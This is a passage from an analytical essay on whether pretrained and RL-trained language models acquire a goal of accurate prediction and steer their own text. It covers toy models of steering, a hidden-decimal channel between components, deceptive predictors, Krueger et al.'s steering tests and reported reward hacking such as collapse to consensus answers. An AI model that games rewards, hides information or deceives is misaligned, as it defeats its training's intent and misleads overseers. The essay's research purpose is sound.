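The differences in the other columns can be large. Suppose that in a popular tutorial, counting the lines in a file called `sales.csv` gives 500, and that 80% of the sessions in the training data with that command come from the tutorial. The accurate prediction for "500" is then at least 80% when measured against the training data, but far lower when measured against what the tool will return, because hardly any real user has the tutorial's file.

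Pretraining loss can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same predictions in pretraining, so any preference among them has to come from inductive bias or from later training.

### Why pretraining does not reward steering

A model steers if it gives a token extra probability because the text after that token will be easier to predict. In the example with two-token texts, half of the stored texts start with A, which has one continuation, and half start with B, which has four. If a model raises its probability for A from 0.5 to 0.9 during pretraining, its average loss on the first token rises from 0.693 to 1.204 nats. Its loss on the second token stays at 0.693, because half of the stored texts still start with B. Steering therefore raises the total loss by 0.511 nats. When the same model writes, A comes up 90% of the time and the second token becomes easier to predict, but the weights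 are no longer being adjusted to reduce loss.

The network's internal activity, by contrast, can affect later losses. When a transformer processes a token, it computes values that it can reuse at later positions, and training adjusts those values to lower the later losses too. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower. Predicting the next word, which is probably "is", requires no information about where the tower stands, but the network starts retrieving such facts as soon as it processes the name.

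A comment on the essay uses a three-part toy model to separate preparation from steering. Each training example has an input x and two items to predict in turn, z1 and z2. The first part, f, turns x into an internal summary, g1 predicts z1 from that summary, and g2 predicts z2 from the summary and the true z1. Training adjusts f and g1 to predict z1 better, and f and g2 to predict z2 better.

If f has limited capacity, training may sacrifice some accuracy on z1 to improve z2, because both predictions depend on f. Training wouldn't make this trade-off with g1. For example, suppose z2 is always 0 when z1 is 0, and hard to predict otherwise. Predicting z1 = 0 more often wouldn't help g2, because g2 receives the true z1 whatever g1 predicted.

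The comment also considers whether g1 might pass hidden information to g2. Let z1 be the Fibonacci number at position x and z2 the one after it (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two). Suppose g1 can compute these numbers but g2 is too small to. For x = 10, g1 could answer 55.0000000000034, which hides the preceding number, 34, in the decimals. If g2 read this answer, it could add 55 and 34 to get 89. Training doesn't teach g1 to do this, because g2 reads the true value of 55 and the extra decimals only make g1 less accurate.

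The result would change if training gave g2 the prediction from g1 instead of the true z1, and used the loss on z2 to adjust f through that prediction. Training would then push f to make g1's output useful to g2.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much models prepare internally for future tokens. They compared ordinary training with a restricted version, in which the loss at one position can't adjust what the network computes at earlier positions. In an artificial task, a small transformer read a series of random numbers. It usually had to return the current number, but sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and return the sum. The sum is much easier to compute if the network calculates each sine when it first reads the number and stores the result.

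Ordinary training produced this behaviour even when the task required the sum only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. The model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after restricted training and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. On ordinary text, the restriction made little difference to a model the size of GPT-2, but Wu and colleagues found that it mattered more for larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion weights. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same trend in informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, but gives no figures.

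These experiments could detect internal preparation but not steering, because they scored predictions of fixed text, where a model can't make later tokens easier to predict by changing its predictions of earlier ones.

### What pretraining leaves open

A model could still steer even though pretraining doesn't reward it. The comment with the toy model accepts that inductive bias might favour a model that recognises its own situation and looks far ahead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that pretraining contains no examples in which a prediction affected the text, so it doesn't teach a model to ignore such effects either.

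Pretraining therefore penalises a model that steers everywhere, but not one that steers only when it is writing. To do that, a model has to distinguish its own text from stored text. If it misclassifies 1% of the stored two-token texts as its own and gives A a probability of 0.9 in those cases, its average loss rises by only 0.005 nats per text. If it gave A a probability of 1 instead, its loss would be infinite in half of those cases. Pretraining thus strongly penalises extreme steering by a model that sometimes misclassifies stored text as its own, but only weakly penalises mild steering.

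### How likely is a fixed camera?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares possible predictors by the "camera", or source of data, that each one tracks. An agent that minimises its log loss tracks the contents of the training set. After training, no training set contains the next token, so this goal is defined only if the agent predicts what would come next if it were still in training. A general inductor weighs every process that might have produced its data by how well that process fits the data. A predictor with a fixed, physical camera tracks something like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022".

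A fixed camera would rule out simulations as a source, but careful prompting can't, because any evidence in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. A model might never include simulations among its explanations, since it doesn't need them to predict its training text, but a general search for explanations would include them.

According to the same work, a general inductor is likely to be the simplest kind of predictor. A fixed camera needs extra information to exclude simulated sources. Suppose a learning method halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the fixed camera needs ten more bits than the general inductor. The fixed camera then starts with 1/1,024 of the general inductor's weight. If the two make the same predictions throughout training, training doesn't change that ratio. Neural networks don't follow such an exact rule, and nobody knows the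 real number of bits, so this example shows only why simplicity matters. One proposed remedy is to collect the data in as simple a way as possible, which would make the real camera easier to describe. That may be hard with a web crawl that has gone through many filters.

Training could also produce a deceptive model, which predicts well only because this serves some other goal. It needs no built-in camera, because it can work out during training which predictions will serve its goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* still considers deception less likely in pretraining than in training a model to satisfy human preferences. Once a model has a good picture of the world, a goal such as minimising log loss can be described very briefly, so an unrelated goal is little simpler. But calculating log loss requires a target token as well as a prediction, and the brief description omits where that token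 comes from, which is what distinguishes the four measures of accuracy.

### Testing for steering

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests of whether a learning method will exploit its influence on what it predicts. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, so its best immediate prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but, if the other number has a variance of 1, reduces the expected squared error in the next round by 1.

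Ordinary gradient descent almost always passed, keeping its predictions near zero. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, so it can select learners that have made their own task easier. It often failed when the population was large.

In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, so a learner that counts only the current round should always defect. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, to count only the current round. In three runs out of five, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

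This happened because the learner usually repeated its last move. It mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, even though defecting would always have earned half a point more in that round. So a learner that treats its present action as evidence about its circumstances can act against a myopic objective without looking ahead.

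The researchers also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but changed the audience more. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, it caused larger changes than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but not in this simulation.

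These experiments test learning methods, and the method closest to pretraining did well. Developers also select among models when they train several and keep the best. Steering still doesn't help a model get chosen if they compare data loss on documents kept out of training, because those documents are fixed too. It could help if they choose by how people respond to text the models wrote.

A 2023 proposal would run the prisoner's dilemma test on finished language models, but researchers would need to tell the model what to maximise. If they do this in the prompt, the result may depend on the wording, and the model may cooperate because it is imitating people who cooperate. If they instead fine-tune the model on rewards for the present round, the result also reflects the new training. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.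 Using an invented language could make simple imitation less likely.

A 2022 experiment on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had extra training on responses that people rated highly, had a similar problem. Researchers gave the models more than 1,000 prompts with instructions to choose with equal probability between options A and B, one harmless and the other offensive or false. Three of the four models gave less probability to the letter of the bad option, possibly to avoid what they would have to write after it. But the letter also appeared next to offensive text in the prompt, and a model could learn to avoid it for that reason without looking ahead. The researchers therefore planned to compare prompts that imply the model will repeat the whole option with prompts that require only the letter.

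They also mentioned a more direct test for models that have only been pretrained. Suppose "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, and in one case it is followed by a strange symbol and then the letter "a" 100 times. The symbol has a loss of 9.2 nats and the 100 tokens after it have almost none, whereas ordinary text of that length has a loss of about 250 nats, at 2.5 nats per token. A far-sighted predictor that measured accuracy against its own output would therefore write the symbol much more often than once in 10,000.

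Imitation couldn't easily explain such a result, but a simple error in the probability of a rare token could, so researchers would need many such symbols. Finding them in a real training corpus would take a lot of work. If the model wrote the symbol at the normal rate, that would be evidence against steering, but it would not show which measure of accuracy the model used or whether it had a goal at all. A consequence-blind predictor would write the symbol at the normal rate under any of the four measures.

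### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning can reward steering because the model's own tokens enter the prefix and the reward depends on the whole response. Training can therefore favour an early token because of what it leads to. The same would happen in the toy model if g2 had to work from g1's prediction.

A model trained this way might come to value reward. As with valuing low loss, it is unclear what this would mean in ordinary use, when the software computes neither. "Reward" could mean the score the response would have received in training, the reader's approval, or the success that the score was meant to measure.

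Even in training, a model can score well without solving the problem. In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement among 32 solutions to the same problem, and it eventually gave nearly the same answer to every problem. A user normally asks for one solution, so there are no others for it to agree with. A model that valued the training score might still give the answer that its other attempts would have given, while one that valued success would try to solve the problem. In a problem about sugar, similar training led another model to answer 0 after it had worked out the right amount. That answer is consistent with valuing the training score over success, but it doesn't show that the model valued either, because training may just have made the answer 0 more likely.

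A reward is often easier than log loss to apply to new text. Log loss needs a target token, and when a model samples freely, there is no target independent of its own output. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems can grade any response, including one that a model writes after training, so there is a definite score it would have given. The score is less definite when people or another model did the grading, especially for responses unlike any they graded.

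If a model already has the goal of predicting text accurately, reinforcement learning might leave it still predicting text, but text of a particular kind. Developers often penalize the model for moving away from its original probabilities. To maximize the reward minus this penalty, the model would multiply each text's original probability by a factor that grows with the text's reward, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

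Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 60% for "sunny", 30% for "rainy" and 10% for "odd", and the reward multiplies the figure for "rainy" by 4. The figures become 60, 120 and 10, which rescale to about 32%, 63% and 5%. A forecaster who started with the same probabilities would get the same result after seeing evidence four times as likely when the word is "rainy" as when it is either of the others. The new probabilities no longer match the training text as a whole, but they could be accurate for the part of it that fits the evidence. Without the penalty, the model would maximise its reward by writing "rainy" every time.

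*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictor of this kind, and describes two ways it might fail. First, pretraining gives a model mechanisms for predicting people who pursue goals, and further training might repurpose them to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the model has to store in its weights a description of the text it should now predict, which a prompt would otherwise supply. If that description is complicated, an agent that works out what will be rewarded could be simpler than the predictor.

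Developers can mix ordinary pretraining into the later training, or use the penalty, to keep the model good at predicting text in general. But a good data loss afterwards would not show that the model still had a goal of accurate prediction.

The later training can also change what a surviving goal refers to. If developers fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses, the stored target tokens are text that the model wrote and a grader selected. Ordinary document collection would not produce such data, and the model might learn to predict AI-written text. Shrivastava and colleagues' method of adding log loss on terminal output tends to have the opposite effect, because its target tokens come from the terminal.

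### Does a predictor need the goal?

Pretraining on human text fits all four measures of accuracy equally well. One could argue that this makes a goal of accurate prediction unlikely to form, since training changes weights in ways that lower the loss, and if a model already predicts well, adding a goal that leaves its predictions the same would not lower the loss further. But ambiguity alone is weak evidence against the goal. Training examples are always compatible with many rules, as with the addition problems, and models still learn particular ones. Inductive bias could settle the measure of accuracy in a similar way, without any training example favouring it.

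A more cautious reading is that the goal might form, but we couldn't predict what it would make a model do. It could make the model's text repetitive, lead an agent to avoid unread files, or change nothing. The entropy of pretrained models tends to rise as they write, which is evidence against the idea that they act to make their own output certain. But this doesn't help us choose between the training data and human text as the measure of accuracy, or show what a model would do with tools it has never used.

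We also may not need to assume a goal. A pretrained model's learned frequencies and its errors already account for the text it writes. A consequence-blind predictor that measured accuracy against its own output would write the same text as a model with no goal, so assuming the goal explains nothing more. This seems the best reading of the present evidence for models that have only been pretrained, though a clear excess of easy continuations in the rare-symbol test would count against it.

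The case is weaker for models that have also had reinforcement learning, because that training rewards some outputs for their consequences. If such a model steered its text toward predictable outcomes, the reward alone might explain it. To attribute the steering to a goal of accurate prediction, researchers would have to show that it happened even when it earned no extra reward.
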